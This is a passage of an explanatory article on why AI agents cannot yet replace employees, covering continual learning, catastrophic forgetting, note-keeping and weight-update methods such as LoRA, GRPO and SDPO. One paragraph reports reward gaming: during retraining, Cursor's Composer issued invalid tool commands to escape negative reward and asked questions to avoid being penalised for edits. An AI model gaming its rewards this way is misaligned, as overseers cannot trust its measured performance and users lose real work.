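# Why AI agents do not yet replace whole employees: continual learning, multimodality and computer use

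## What it would mean for an agent to replace an employee

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop. It takes an action with a tool, such as a web browser or an email account, receives the result, and continues until it judges the task done. Companies have built agents for software engineering, research and customer service, and people in the industry often call them "drop-in replacements" for human workers. Critics answer that agents can do many tasks but cannot do a whole job. They usually point to three limitations: agents do not keep learning after release (continual learning), they take in images, video and sound poorly (multimodality), and they operate ordinary software unreliably (computer use). Whether the critics are right depends on evidence from tests and workplaces, and on what it means to replace an employee.

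### One request from start to finish

Suppose a paper supplier bills a firm £4,310 for an order that the firm recorded as £3,910. The office manager types to an agent, "Find out why this invoice is too high and draft a reply to the supplier."

Much of what an agent does depends on training that finished months earlier. At the centre of the agent is a model, a computer program that uses a very large collection of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers arrive at the weights, which nobody writes by hand. In pre-training, the longest stage, the model receives billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.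 For a language model, pre-training consists mainly of predicting the next token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one.

Developers then refine the result. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data, such as a large collection of radiological images. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they led to a higher reward. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, published in October 2025. In his example, the model makes perhaps hundreds of attempts at a maths problem. The training process compares each final answer with the correct one and makes every step of the successful attempts more likely, including any mistakes made before reaching the right answer. Karpathy thinks this is a very poor way to learn, though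 better than earlier methods.

Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. The office manager's agent therefore starts from the same numbers as every other customer's.

A model cannot open a mailbox by itself, so the software around it does that. Engineers call this software the harness (Bengio and colleagues use the word "scaffolding"). The harness first puts the manager's sentence, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools into the model's context window, which is the limited amount of text, images and other input that the model can take into account at one time. The model then produces, one token at a time, a command to search the mailbox for the supplier's name. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the window and calls the model again.

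On the next round the agent opens the invoice, which is a scanned page, so the model has to read an image. The order is in an accounting program. If that program offers a connection for other software, the harness can query it directly; otherwise the agent has to click and type on the screen as a person would. A few rounds later the agent finds an email in which a colleague agreed to pay £400 extra for express delivery, so the invoice is correct and the firm's record is out of date. The agent reports this to the manager, and the loop ends because it has no further action to take.

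Each round adds material to the agent's finite context window. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe choosing what goes into the window as a task that recurs throughout an agent's run. The choice matters because a model uses what is in its window far better than what it was trained on. Karpathy compares a model's weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the window to working memory. A model asked about a book often gives a roughly correct answer from its weights alone, but it does much better when the full chapter is in its window.

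Now suppose the manager replies that express delivery always goes to a separate account. The agent can follow that rule for the rest of the session. This is in-context learning, in which a model does better because of something in its context window while its weights stay the same. A new session the next morning starts with the same weights but without the earlier conversation, so the agent has the rule only if the harness saved it and loads it again.

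### Four claims about replacement

People who argue about whether agents will replace workers may have any of four claims in mind. The example of the accounts clerk who would ordinarily have dealt with that invoice shows how these claims differ.

| Claim | For an accounts clerk | What would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent can do a task | It matches an invoice to its order | A test on a batch of invoices |
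| An agent can do most tasks in the occupation | It does most of what the job description lists | Tests across the whole list |
| An agent can hold one position for months with ordinary supervision | The firm leaves the clerk's post to the agent, and the manager spends about as much time on it as on a clerk | A long trial in a working office |
| Employment in the occupation falls | Fewer people work as accounts clerks | Employment statistics |

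"Replacing a full employee" here means holding the position for months under ordinary supervision. A manager supervising a competent person in the same post hands out work, answers questions, looks over some of the results and corrects mistakes, but does not check every entry or explain the firm's customs again each morning. The period is months because a single good week does little to show whether the agent will cope when a supplier changes its prices or the firm changes its rules, or whether small errors will build up in the books until the end of the quarter.

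An agent can do most of a clerk's tasks without replacing the clerk, although a position looks like a list of tasks. Suppose the job has ten tasks and the agent does nine of them: it records incoming invoices, matches them to orders, assigns costs to accounts, prepares payments, checks the bank statement, chases late customers, answers routine queries, files documents and drafts the monthly report. The tenth is handling exceptions, such as an invoice with no order behind it, a supplier's message that its bank details have changed (which may be true or fraudulent), or a director's remark in the corridor that one payment should wait until a dispute is over. These exceptions have no fixed place in the week and come up during the other nine tasks, so somebody who knows the accounts well enough to take over has to be available.

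A person may also have to stay to find the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent processes 200 invoices a week and gets 95% of them right, leaving ten wrong. If it marks the doubtful ones, and those include all ten errors, a person only has to check the marked invoices. If it doesn't, someone has to look through all 200 to find the ten, and much of the saving is lost. A test that reports only accuracy doesn't distinguish between these cases, because the accuracy is the same in both.

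Karpathy expects something like this division of labour even in call centres, which he regards as unusually easy to automate because the work is digital and repetitive. He expects some staff to remain at first, with AI handling about 80% of the volume and passing the other 20% to people, who would each supervise a team of perhaps five AIs. In the same conversation, Patel speculated that if AI did 99% of a job, the person doing the last 1% would be the bottleneck, and that person's wages might rise steeply until AI did the last 1% too. Karpathy did not think this was happening in radiology, the example they were discussing.

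Radiology shows how far apart the top and bottom rows of the table can be. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton once predicted that the occupation would disappear. Karpathy thinks computer vision has since become very good at recognising what radiologists look for, but the number of radiologists has grown, because the job also involves patients and a lot of other messy work.

Employment can fall without any agent filling a clerk's position. If agents took over nine tasks in ten at a firm with five clerks, the firm might keep one or two clerks for the rest. Employment might also hold up for years after an agent could do the whole job, because firms were slow to buy it or because lower prices increased demand for bookkeeping. Changes in employment alone therefore would not prove whether agents can do a clerk's whole job.

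Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, objects to treating the position as the unit of analysis. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he distinguishes the growth of a technology's capabilities from the products built on it, their early adoption, and the slow reorganisation of work around them. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried replacing their steam boilers with electric generators, which did not work well. The benefits came after some 40 years, once owners had rearranged the factory around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired. He expects the same of AI agents. If he is right, firms may seldom replace a clerk with an agent, because they will have divided up the work so differently that the clerk's position no longer exists.

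That is a reasonable forecast about firms. The argument about missing abilities is about whether an agent could do the clerk's job if a firm asked it to, which the forecast leaves open.

### The intern one would hire

Karpathy set roughly this standard in October 2025, when Patel asked him why he spoke of a "decade of agents" while others in the industry were calling 2025 the year of agents. Karpathy answered that people should think of an agent as an employee or intern they would hire, and he asked when Patel would prefer to give his own staff's work to Claude or to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He said this was not yet possible because the agents "just don't work".

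Interns set a modest standard of skill, and a model would outperform them on many written tasks. But the standard is demanding in other ways, because a firm expects an intern to follow work across emails, meetings and shared screens, find their way around unfamiliar programs, and remember an instruction the following week.

Karpathy named four things that agents lacked:

- **Intelligence.** His fullest example came from nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that he had written to show every step in building a small chatbot. Coding agents kept trying to put in a standard component for coordinating several chips. He had left it out on purpose and written his own routine, and the agents went on misreading his code as the usual kind. He blamed too much memory of how people on the internet normally do things.
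- **Multimodality.** He said only that agents were not multimodal enough. He did remark elsewhere in the interview that slides are much harder to automate than code, partly because a slide is an arrangement of graphics in space.
- **Computer use.** Karpathy had tried this himself in OpenAI's early years, with an agent that operated web pages by keyboard and mouse. In his view the attempt came far too early, because there was no language model to build it on.
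- **Continual learning.** "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it."

Andrej Karpathy thought the problems were tractable and would take about a decade to solve, an estimate he described as intuition. By February 2026 he thought much more highly of coding agents, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. He has since joined Anthropic, as Axios reported in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (May 2026).

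In a related essay that June, Patel (2025) wrote that models could already do many of the subtasks in office work, but that he still hired people for them because a model does not improve with practice as an employee does.

Some of the disagreement about whether agents "work" comes from different definitions of "agent". The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents one day before he came across the interview with Karpathy. Willison (2025) noted that Karpathy meant a substitute for a human worker, while his own definition was a model running tools in a loop. He agreed that human replacements were not coming in 2025, but held that good coding agents had already arrived. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a definition between these two, in which an agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks "with little to no human oversight".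 A system can meet this definition for half an hour without being able to replace an employee.

### Which gaps belong to the model

Some abilities on Karpathy's list can come only from training the model, while the harness might supply others. Intelligence, in his sense, depends mostly on the model. A harness can catch some mistakes by making an agent run its code and read the error messages, but it cannot make the model understand why a program departs from the usual pattern.

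Multimodality also depends mainly on training. A harness can transcribe a recorded call or extract the text from a scanned invoice, which is often enough. But the model never receives what the conversion leaves out, such as a speaker's hesitation or a handwritten note in the margin.

The harness and the model share the work of computer use more evenly. The harness takes screenshots and carries out the clicks, while the model has to recognise what is on the screen and choose where to click. If a program offers a direct connection, the harness can use that instead of the screen, so a weakness in computer use may not matter for that program.

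Continual learning is the hardest to assign to either the harness or the model, and Karpathy described it in two ways. An agent that forgets what its manager said yesterday could get by with a good system of notes, which the harness would provide. But he also compared the missing process to sleep, when he thinks the brain turns the day's events into lasting knowledge. The equivalent for a model would be a change to its weights, perhaps a small set of them for each user. Better notes would fix the forgetting, but it is not obvious that they would do much to turn experience into lasting knowledge.

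The boundary also moves as models change. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so engineers built context resets into the harness. The paper gives this as an example of how a harness encodes assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, which can become outdated when a better model arrives. An agent's score therefore applies to one model in one harness. A failed task may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the harness was built for a different model.

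## Continual learning: what it is and why deployed models lack it

The harness could save the office manager's rule about express delivery and load it the next morning. Whether that counts as continual learning depends on the definition, and researchers use several.

### One formula for notes and weights

Continual learning is lasting improvement from a sequence of experiences without the loss of earlier abilities. Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a test built from linked work assignments, write it as an update:

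(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

The subscript n counts the updates. The other symbols mean the following:

- θ (theta) is the model's weights.
- s is what the agent has stored outside the weights for later use, such as notes, saved procedures and records of past cases. The harness holds it.
- e is the experience available for the update: what the agent did, what its tools returned, and any correction or reward.
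- U is the rule that turns the old weights and the old store into new ones. It can be a training run, or an instruction to add a line to a file at the end of each session.

In the office example, e is the manager's message about express delivery. If the update U writes the rule into a file, it changes s, which includes the file, but not the model's weights θ. Zhao and colleagues write this as U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′). If U is a training run on the message, it changes θ instead.

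The firm's records are not part of s, so when the agent corrects the order from £3,910 to £4,310, it changes a record in the accounting program but learns nothing. A summary of the episode that the harness keeps for the model would be part of s.

The formula alone is too permissive to be a definition. An agent that wrote "all invoices are correct" in its notes would satisfy it. The definition adds that later work must improve and earlier abilities must survive, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) measures both. A model learns several tasks in order and is retested on all of them after every stage. Backward transfer is the final accuracy on an earlier task minus the accuracy just after the model learned it, averaged over tasks, so a negative figure means forgetting. Forward transfer is the accuracy on a task just before the model trains on it minus the original model's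 accuracy on that task. A positive figure means that earlier training helped with the new task.

The same paper defines continual learning as growing competence in a changing world. By that definition, a model also fails if it keeps a belief after the fact has changed. The paper calls this "catastrophic memorizing", the opposite of forgetting. A clerk has this problem if they still believe a supplier's old bank details are current after the supplier has changed them.

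### What continual learning is not

Several familiar techniques overlap with continual learning without amounting to it.

| Term | What happens | Why it may fall short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-context learning | The agent follows a correction in its context window | The effect ends with the session unless the harness saves something |
| A store of facts | The agent looks up a price list or a manual | Looking things up changes neither θ nor s |
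| Personalisation | The system adapts to one user | The user may have filled in a form once, and the agent may get no better at the work |
| Online learning | Predictions, feedback and updates alternate as experience arrives | The term describes the timing, and old abilities may still disappear |
| Test-time training | The system trains on the very input it is handling | It may discard the change before the next input |
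| Periodic release | The developer replaces the model for everyone | The developer chooses the data, which may include nothing from this office |

Personalisation comes closest to continual learning when it continues as the user interacts with the model. *WASP* (2026) describes a system that compresses a user's history into a small, fixed-size record and updates it as new interactions arrive. A second network turns the record into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour while the model's own weights stay frozen. This would be continual learning if the adapter made the agent better at the user's work as well as at matching the user's tastes.

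Test-time training counts as continual learning if the model keeps useful adjustments to its weights. One method in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* doesn't qualify because it adjusts the weights for each input and then resets them, so nothing accumulates.

### Three hard cases

An agent that reads its own notes each morning but never adds to them is only consulting a manual, because s stays the same. An agent that records corrections and makes fewer mistakes as a result meets the definition, even though its weights don't change. An older definition would exclude it. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the classical research, all of which a note-taking agent breaks: learning happens in a separate training stage, ability is stored in the weights, and updates come from training on supplied data.

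A person who can form no new memories of any kind, but who keeps a careful notebook, is in much the same position. Only the notebook changes, but with it the person could apply the express-delivery rule for years, so it seems fair to say that the two together learn. However, the notebook takes longer to read as it fills up, and an experienced clerk would struggle to write down what makes an invoice look suspicious at a glance. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, describe a similar limit for agents. Past experiences compete for space in the context window, and the model has to process them again each time. Weights take up no space in the window, but they are harder to change, and a change that helps one task can hurt another.

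The third case is a model that its developer retrains every month on all customers' data. Here θ changes, and the improvement can last. But if the developer trains each new model from scratch on everything collected so far, each one learns from more data without building on the previous model. The training also serves all customers rather than this one office. The office manager's correction is one among millions, and it may have little effect on the model because other firms book express delivery differently.

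Updating a model more often does not solve this, because an office manager could still have to repeat the same instruction to every new version. ByteDance planned to update its Doubao-Seed-Evolving model two to four times a month, according to Huanqiu's *Seedance 2.5将于7月上线,服务具身智能、工业制造等产业场景* (2026). Cursor, which makes a coding tool, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the company released a new version as often as every five hours.

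*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) sets a much stricter standard. The learner gets no signal when the task changes, learns in a single run without resets, and keeps updating throughout. A model retrained monthly fails the last condition, though a note-taking agent could in principle meet all three.

A deployed agent that keeps a file of notes therefore has a form of continual learning, though perhaps a weak one. But its weights generally do not change in response to one employer's experience, partly because of a problem that researchers have known about since the 1980s.

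### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add, an experiment described in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). The network first trained on the 17 sums that add 1 and a number from 1 to 9, in either order, until it got them all right. It then trained on the 17 sums that involve adding 2. Its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

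People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but less drastically. In one type of experiment, volunteers learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal"), then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. According to *APECS*, a paper on a model of human memory, the volunteers still recall around half of the first list.

French attributes the network's collapse to the way it stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights. Sharing weights lets the network generalise from one sum to another, but it also means that changing the weights for one sum changes the answers to others. The stability–plasticity problem, as French calls it, is the general difficulty of building a system that responds to new information without being badly disrupted by it.

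The 1989 result depends on the design of the network. *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* (2021) repeats the addition experiment with a different design and finds no forgetting. Training on the ones also reduced the error on the twos, and later training on the twos further reduced the error on the ones. But addition is very regular, so a network that has found the rule for one set of sums has little to unlearn for the next. The facts of an office are less regular, and knowing where express delivery goes does not help anyone work out which supplier is in dispute.

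Today's language models still forget when trained further, though to very different degrees. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) collects earlier findings in which further training lowered models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by about 2% to 10%. One of the studies it lists found that some models deteriorated sharply while others barely changed.

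Some apparent forgetting may be a failure to use an ability that is still there. French describes an early finding that networks could often relearn seemingly lost associations very quickly, although later work showed that this was not always true. Another study in the *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* collection concludes that fine-tuning can skew a language model's inference about which task it has been given without erasing its ability to do the task.

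*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the weights that score each possible next token, specifically those for tokens that rarely appear in the new data. Changing one setting of the training algorithm for that part of the model removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight set-ups. The models tested had at most 12 billion weights.

A model can also forget when its weights stay fixed, if new lessons push old ones out of its written notes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* includes a method that improves a model only by rewriting its standing instructions. Accuracy on questions about company finances rose by almost 40% during training, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the method rewrote the instructions for biology questions.

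### A model with one weight

A model with a single weight, w, is enough to show how forgetting happens and what the standard remedies do. Suppose the model's output is w, and the correct output is 1 for task A and 3 for task B. The error is the squared distance from the correct output, so it is (w − 1)² on A and (w − 3)² on B.

Training on A brings w to 1. The model is then trained on B alone, and each step moves w half of the remaining distance to 3. As w goes from 1 to 2, 2.5 and 2.75, the error on A grows from 0 to 1, 2.25 and about 3.06. At w = 3, the model is perfect on B and has an error of 4 on A. The error on A wasn't measured during training on B, so nothing stopped it from growing.

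One remedy, regularisation, adds a penalty for moving away from the old value. The training now minimises

(w − 3)² + λ(w − 1)²

where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the slope is zero, so 2(w − 3) + 2λ(w − 1) = 0, which gives w = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ).

| λ | w | Error on A | Error on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
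| 9 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 3.24 |

The model forgets A if there is no penalty and hardly learns B if the penalty is very strong, which is the simplest form of the stability–plasticity problem.

The other remedy, replay, mixes old examples into the new training data. With equal numbers of examples from A and B, training minimises (w − 1)² + (w − 3)² and again gives w = 2. The two remedies agree here because the penalty equals the error on A. In a real model, the penalty only roughly approximates the error on old tasks, whereas replay measures that error on actual examples.

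A single weight cannot satisfy both tasks, so some error is unavoidable. Larger models often have enough weights to fit both tasks, but they still forget the first. For example, a model could have a second weight, v, that is used only in task B, so that its output is w on A and w + v on B. Setting w = 1 and v = 2 would solve both tasks. But ordinary training on B alone, starting from w = 1 and v = 0, raises both weights equally and stops at w = 2 and v = 1. The model then gets B right but has an error of 1 on A.

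Replay finds the perfect solution because the examples from A keep pulling w back to 1. A penalty that applies only to w, the weight A depends on, also finds it. An equal penalty on both weights would leave some error on each task. Regularisation methods such as the one James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017 therefore estimate how important each weight was to the earlier tasks and protect the important ones more strongly.

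Doing this reliably for billions of weights is hard. *MSSR* (2026), a paper on replay for language models, cites that difficulty as one reason to prefer replay, which requires changing only the training data. But replay needs the old data, which are often inaccessible, as *A Deafening Silence* points out. A firm training a purchased model on its own invoices, for example, would not normally have the developer's original training text.

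### Why providers keep the weights fixed

Even if forgetting were solved, providers would have other reasons not to let each customer's work change the weights.

The first reason is that customers share a model. If the express-delivery rule went into the shared weights, it could affect every other firm's books. Giving each customer a separate copy would avoid this but would be very expensive. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, so 10,000 customers would need 10,000 terabytes.

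Adapters need much less storage than separate copies of the model, because the provider can keep one copy and switch only the small set of extra weights. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) reports a method for compressing many adapters that used up to 96 times less memory than storing them separately, with nearly the same performance. Storage is now a weaker reason for deployed models to lack continual learning than it once was.

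Learning from little feedback looks like a harder problem. Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves from each example or piece of feedback. A competent clerk can learn the delivery rule by hearing it once. Each of Cursor's five-hour cycles uses billions of tokens from user interactions, and Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy and that progress requires large batches. In a test on users, the retrained Composer made 2.28% more edits that stayed in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The comparison with the clerk is not quite fair, because Cursor was trying to improve the model for everybody rather than teach it one rule, but a single office produces far less feedback than Cursor uses.

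A deployed agent also gets only one try at most situations, whereas a model in training can attempt the same case again and again (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026, *CLaaS*). The system described in the paper stores past attempts and trains on them repeatedly, which improved its sample efficiency. On the one task tested, weight updates led to less forgetting than in-context learning, so changing the weights does not always cause more forgetting.

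Feedback can also be hard to attribute to a particular step. Suppose an agent takes 60 steps to prepare a monthly report, and two weeks later the manager writes that the totals were wrong. The message does not identify the faulty step, and training that made all 60 steps less likely would also discourage the 59 that were done correctly.

Sometimes the model learns the wrong lesson. Cursor at first threw out any attempt in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor's engineers found both problems and changed the rewards, but an accounts office would have nobody to do that.

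Privacy is another concern. A provider can store one firm's notes separately and delete them on request. If the provider trained shared weights on those notes, a supplier's confidential discount might appear in an answer to a competitor, and the provider could not remove it by deleting a file. Separate adapters should reduce this risk, but there is little evidence that they do. *Macaron-V1* (2026) describes a system that could add an adapter for each user, but states that its release did not evaluate the adapters' privacy.

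Finally, a model with new weights may behave differently from the one the provider tested. Cursor runs tests before every release to catch anything that has become worse. That is manageable for one shared model, but a provider that updated separate weights for 10,000 customers every night would have to test 10,000 models each time. Freezing the shared part does not remove the need for testing. *Macaron-V1* acknowledges that the system's behaviour can still change when the adapters or the harness do.

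An agent that writes a bad rule in its notes will also behave in ways that nobody tested, yet providers still let agents keep notes. The difference is that the office manager can open the file, find the rule and delete it.

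## Ways a deployed agent can learn: context, written notes and weight updates

The office manager has told the agent once that express delivery goes to a separate account. The agent can apply that correction next month only if it is stored. The harness can save the whole conversation and replay it in the context window, or save a short note based on it. Alternatively, a training run can change the model's weights.

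| Route | What it stores | What it costs | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past attempts in context | The agent's actions, the results and the feedback, word for word | Space in the window, and the computing needed to process the history | Whatever no longer fits |
| Written notes and skills | Facts, lessons and procedures | Extra work to write the notes and find the right ones | Details that the notes leave out |
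| Weight updates | Changed numbers, often in a small add-on | Training chips, a lot of feedback, and testing afterwards | Possibly some earlier abilities, and the chance to read or delete a single lesson |

### Replaying past attempts

After each task, the harness saves a record of the request, every command the agent gave, what the tools returned and the outcome. Before the next task, it loads as many of these records as fit in the context window, followed by the new request. The model needs no training, so a lesson from one task is available in the next.

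The main limit is space. Mirtaheri and colleagues, who compared this route with weight updates, allowed 75,776 tokens for past attempts, about the length of a short novel. When the agent was fixing bugs in a software project, that was enough space for records of only about six of its previous 21 tasks. At roughly 12,000 tokens a task, an agent doing three such tasks every working day would produce about 4.5 million tokens in six months.

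Once the space is full, the harness has to leave some records out. It can drop the oldest records as new ones arrive, which may discard a rule that still applies. It can also keep the first records and add no more, but then the agent stops learning this way.

A larger context window would postpone the problem but may not solve it, because a model can fail to use text that is in its window. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) cites several tests in which this happened, though they date from 2024 and today's models may do better. Patel's essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the hope that a larger window might be enough, since people often say that a new employee takes six months to become productive, and a model could perhaps hold those six months in its window.

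### Writing notes and skills

The harness can also prompt the model to write down what it learned and keep only those notes. A note may be a fact ("express delivery has its own account"), a reflection on a mistake ("I trusted the order record and should have searched the email first") or a procedure, such as the steps for tracing a mismatched invoice. Developers often call a saved procedure a skill, and it can include working code as well as instructions.

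Notes also accumulate, so many systems load only a few at a time. The harness compares the new request with the stored notes, by shared words or by a numerical measure of how similar their meanings are, and puts the closest matches in the context window.

A note of 20 tokens can replace a record of 12,000, but the agent has to decide what to leave out before it knows which details it will need later. If the manager was talking about one supplier and the note doesn't mention that, the agent will apply the rule to every supplier. The search can also fail, for example if a new invoice lists a "courier surcharge" and the harness doesn't match it to the note on express delivery.

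Notes do not always work better than raw records. An earlier comparison, CL-Bench, found that replaying raw records could outperform purpose-built memory systems, which is partly why Mirtaheri and colleagues tested only raw records.

### Changing the weights with LoRA

Weight updates for a single office would normally go into an adapter, and the most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation.

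Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Suppose one of these, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two much narrower matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If B has 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and 4,096 columns, together they hold 262,144 numbers, which is 1.6% of the number in W. Training adjusts only the numbers in A and B. The width of 32, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves as it did before.

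A provider can remove the adapter and get the original model back, but it cannot easily remove a single lesson from A and B.

LoRA determines where a weight change is stored, so it has to be combined with a training method that computes the change. Two such methods matter most here.

### GRPO: comparing several attempts

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times and a grader gives each attempt a reward. The method then calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average:

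Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r)

Suppose four attempts at a task receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting the mean, 0.5, gives advantages of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Training then makes every token in the two successes more likely and every token in the two failures less likely. If only one attempt had succeeded, the mean would be 0.25, and the success would get +0.75 and each failure −0.25. A rare success therefore has a stronger effect than a common one.

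GRPO also limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model. In the version that Mirtaheri and colleagues used, an attempt with a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by 28%, and an attempt with a negative advantage stops lowering it once it has fallen by 20%.

The method has three weaknesses for an agent at work:

- All the tokens in an attempt get the same advantage, whether they helped or not.
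- If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if every attempt succeeds.
- The model has to try the same situation several times. An accounts agent cannot send one customer four different payment reminders and see which gets the money.

### SDPO: learning from a copy that has seen the feedback

GRPO reduces the result of an attempt to one number, so it loses the detail in the manager's message about what was wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that can use the wording of such a message, called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO).

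In distillation, one model (the student) learns to match another (the teacher). SDPO uses the same model in both roles:

1. The student attempts the task.
2. Feedback arrives, such as an error message or a correction.
3. The teacher receives the original request together with the feedback. It doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the student's attempt token by token and calculates how likely it would now consider each possible next token.
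4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

At each point in the attempt, a token's advantage is log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability). Suppose the agent gave the account name "Supplies" a probability of 80% and "Delivery" 10% when it recorded the £400 for express delivery. Given the manager's message, the teacher assigns them 4% and 90%. The advantage is log(0.04/0.80), or about −3.0, for "Supplies" and log(0.90/0.10), or about +2.2, for "Delivery". The teacher and student assign similar probabilities to the rest of the entry, so the advantages there are close to zero and training mostly changes the account name.

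A model trained on only one such example could still move ordinary delivery charges to the new account too, because nothing in the calculation prevents this. The model might need other examples to learn which charges belong there.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming-contest questions with the openly available Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. These figures measure progress on questions the model had practised, though the grader ran only half of each question's tests during training and all of them for the final scores.

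SDPO depends on the teacher's ability to interpret the feedback. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) combines the two, using GRPO to train on correct attempts and SDPO to train on failed ones.

### Learning without forgetting

Both GRPO and SDPO train a model on its own attempts, which researchers call on-policy training. Ordinary fine-tuning trains it to reproduce answers that somebody else wrote, which tends to cause more forgetting. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, all three methods slightly lowered the model's average score on other tests of instruction-following, writing and knowledge, from 43.5 before training to 42.4 after SDPO, 41.8 after GRPO and 41.4 after fine-tuning on the teacher's written answers.

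*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) has the most encouraging result on forgetting. Its method also uses one model as teacher and student, but the teacher is given an expert's worked example instead of feedback. The student generates its own answer, and training moves its output closer to the teacher's.

The teacher, which is the base model given an example, got 100% right on a test of choosing the correct command for a software tool. Without an example, the base model got 42%. The teacher's answers also stayed closer to the base model's usual behaviour than those of a model fine-tuned on the same examples, with a distance of 0.68 compared with 1.26 on a standard measure of difference between probabilities. A smaller distance should mean less forgetting.

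They then trained one model on three skills in turn. It learned each new skill and kept the earlier ones, along with unrelated abilities it had started with. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each skill fell once training moved on to the next. These results are good evidence that forgetting can be controlled over a short sequence. But each of the three skills came with expert demonstrations, whereas an agent in an accounts office would have to learn hundreds of small lessons, rarely with a worked example.

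In long runs, SDPO's teacher and student can also get worse together, because the teacher usually changes along with the student. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) describes a run on chemistry questions in which the latest student replaced the teacher every 50 steps. Accuracy peaked at 74.4% at step 187, collapsed to zero at step 189 and never recovered. A run with a more cautious rule, which replaced the teacher only three times in 300 steps, finished at 80.6%. A provider that let agents retrain overnight would need to detect such a collapse before the next workday and keep an earlier version to restore.

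### Training while reading

In test-time training, a model trains on the input it is handling. Text suits this method because each next token provides the correct answer for the model's prediction. The model reads part of a long document, predicts each next token, and adjusts some of its weights according to its errors. It then reads the next part with the adjusted weights, so it can retain some information from earlier pages without keeping all of them in its context window.

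Developers can now add test-time training to an existing model instead of building a special one. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, does this by adjusting a set of weights that nearly every language model already has.

Another method, TTRL, needs no document or grader. *Continual Learning in Transition* describes how a model answers the same question several times and trains as if the most common answer were correct. But if the model usually makes the same mistake, training will reinforce it.

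*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on test-time training and related methods. Some of these methods add a periodic "sleep" phase that moves experience from the context window into the weights, much as Karpathy suggested. In the human brain, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the hippocampus seems to store new memories quickly and with little overlap, while the neocortex changes gradually. An agent could similarly rely on its notes during the day and train on them at night. Most test-time training is still designed for long documents or single questions, so there is little evidence of how well this would work over months in a job.

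### A direct comparison of context and weights

Mirtaheri and colleagues' paper, dated 17 November 2026, tests context and weight updates under the same conditions. The model was Qwen3.5-9B, which has about 9 billion weights. It worked through 109 tasks in four environments:

- 22 bug reports from xarray, a software library for scientific data
- 21 tasks involving files in a simulated set of apps
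- 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory, where the agent typed commands to find a temperature or melting point
- 44 faulty queries to repair on one financial database

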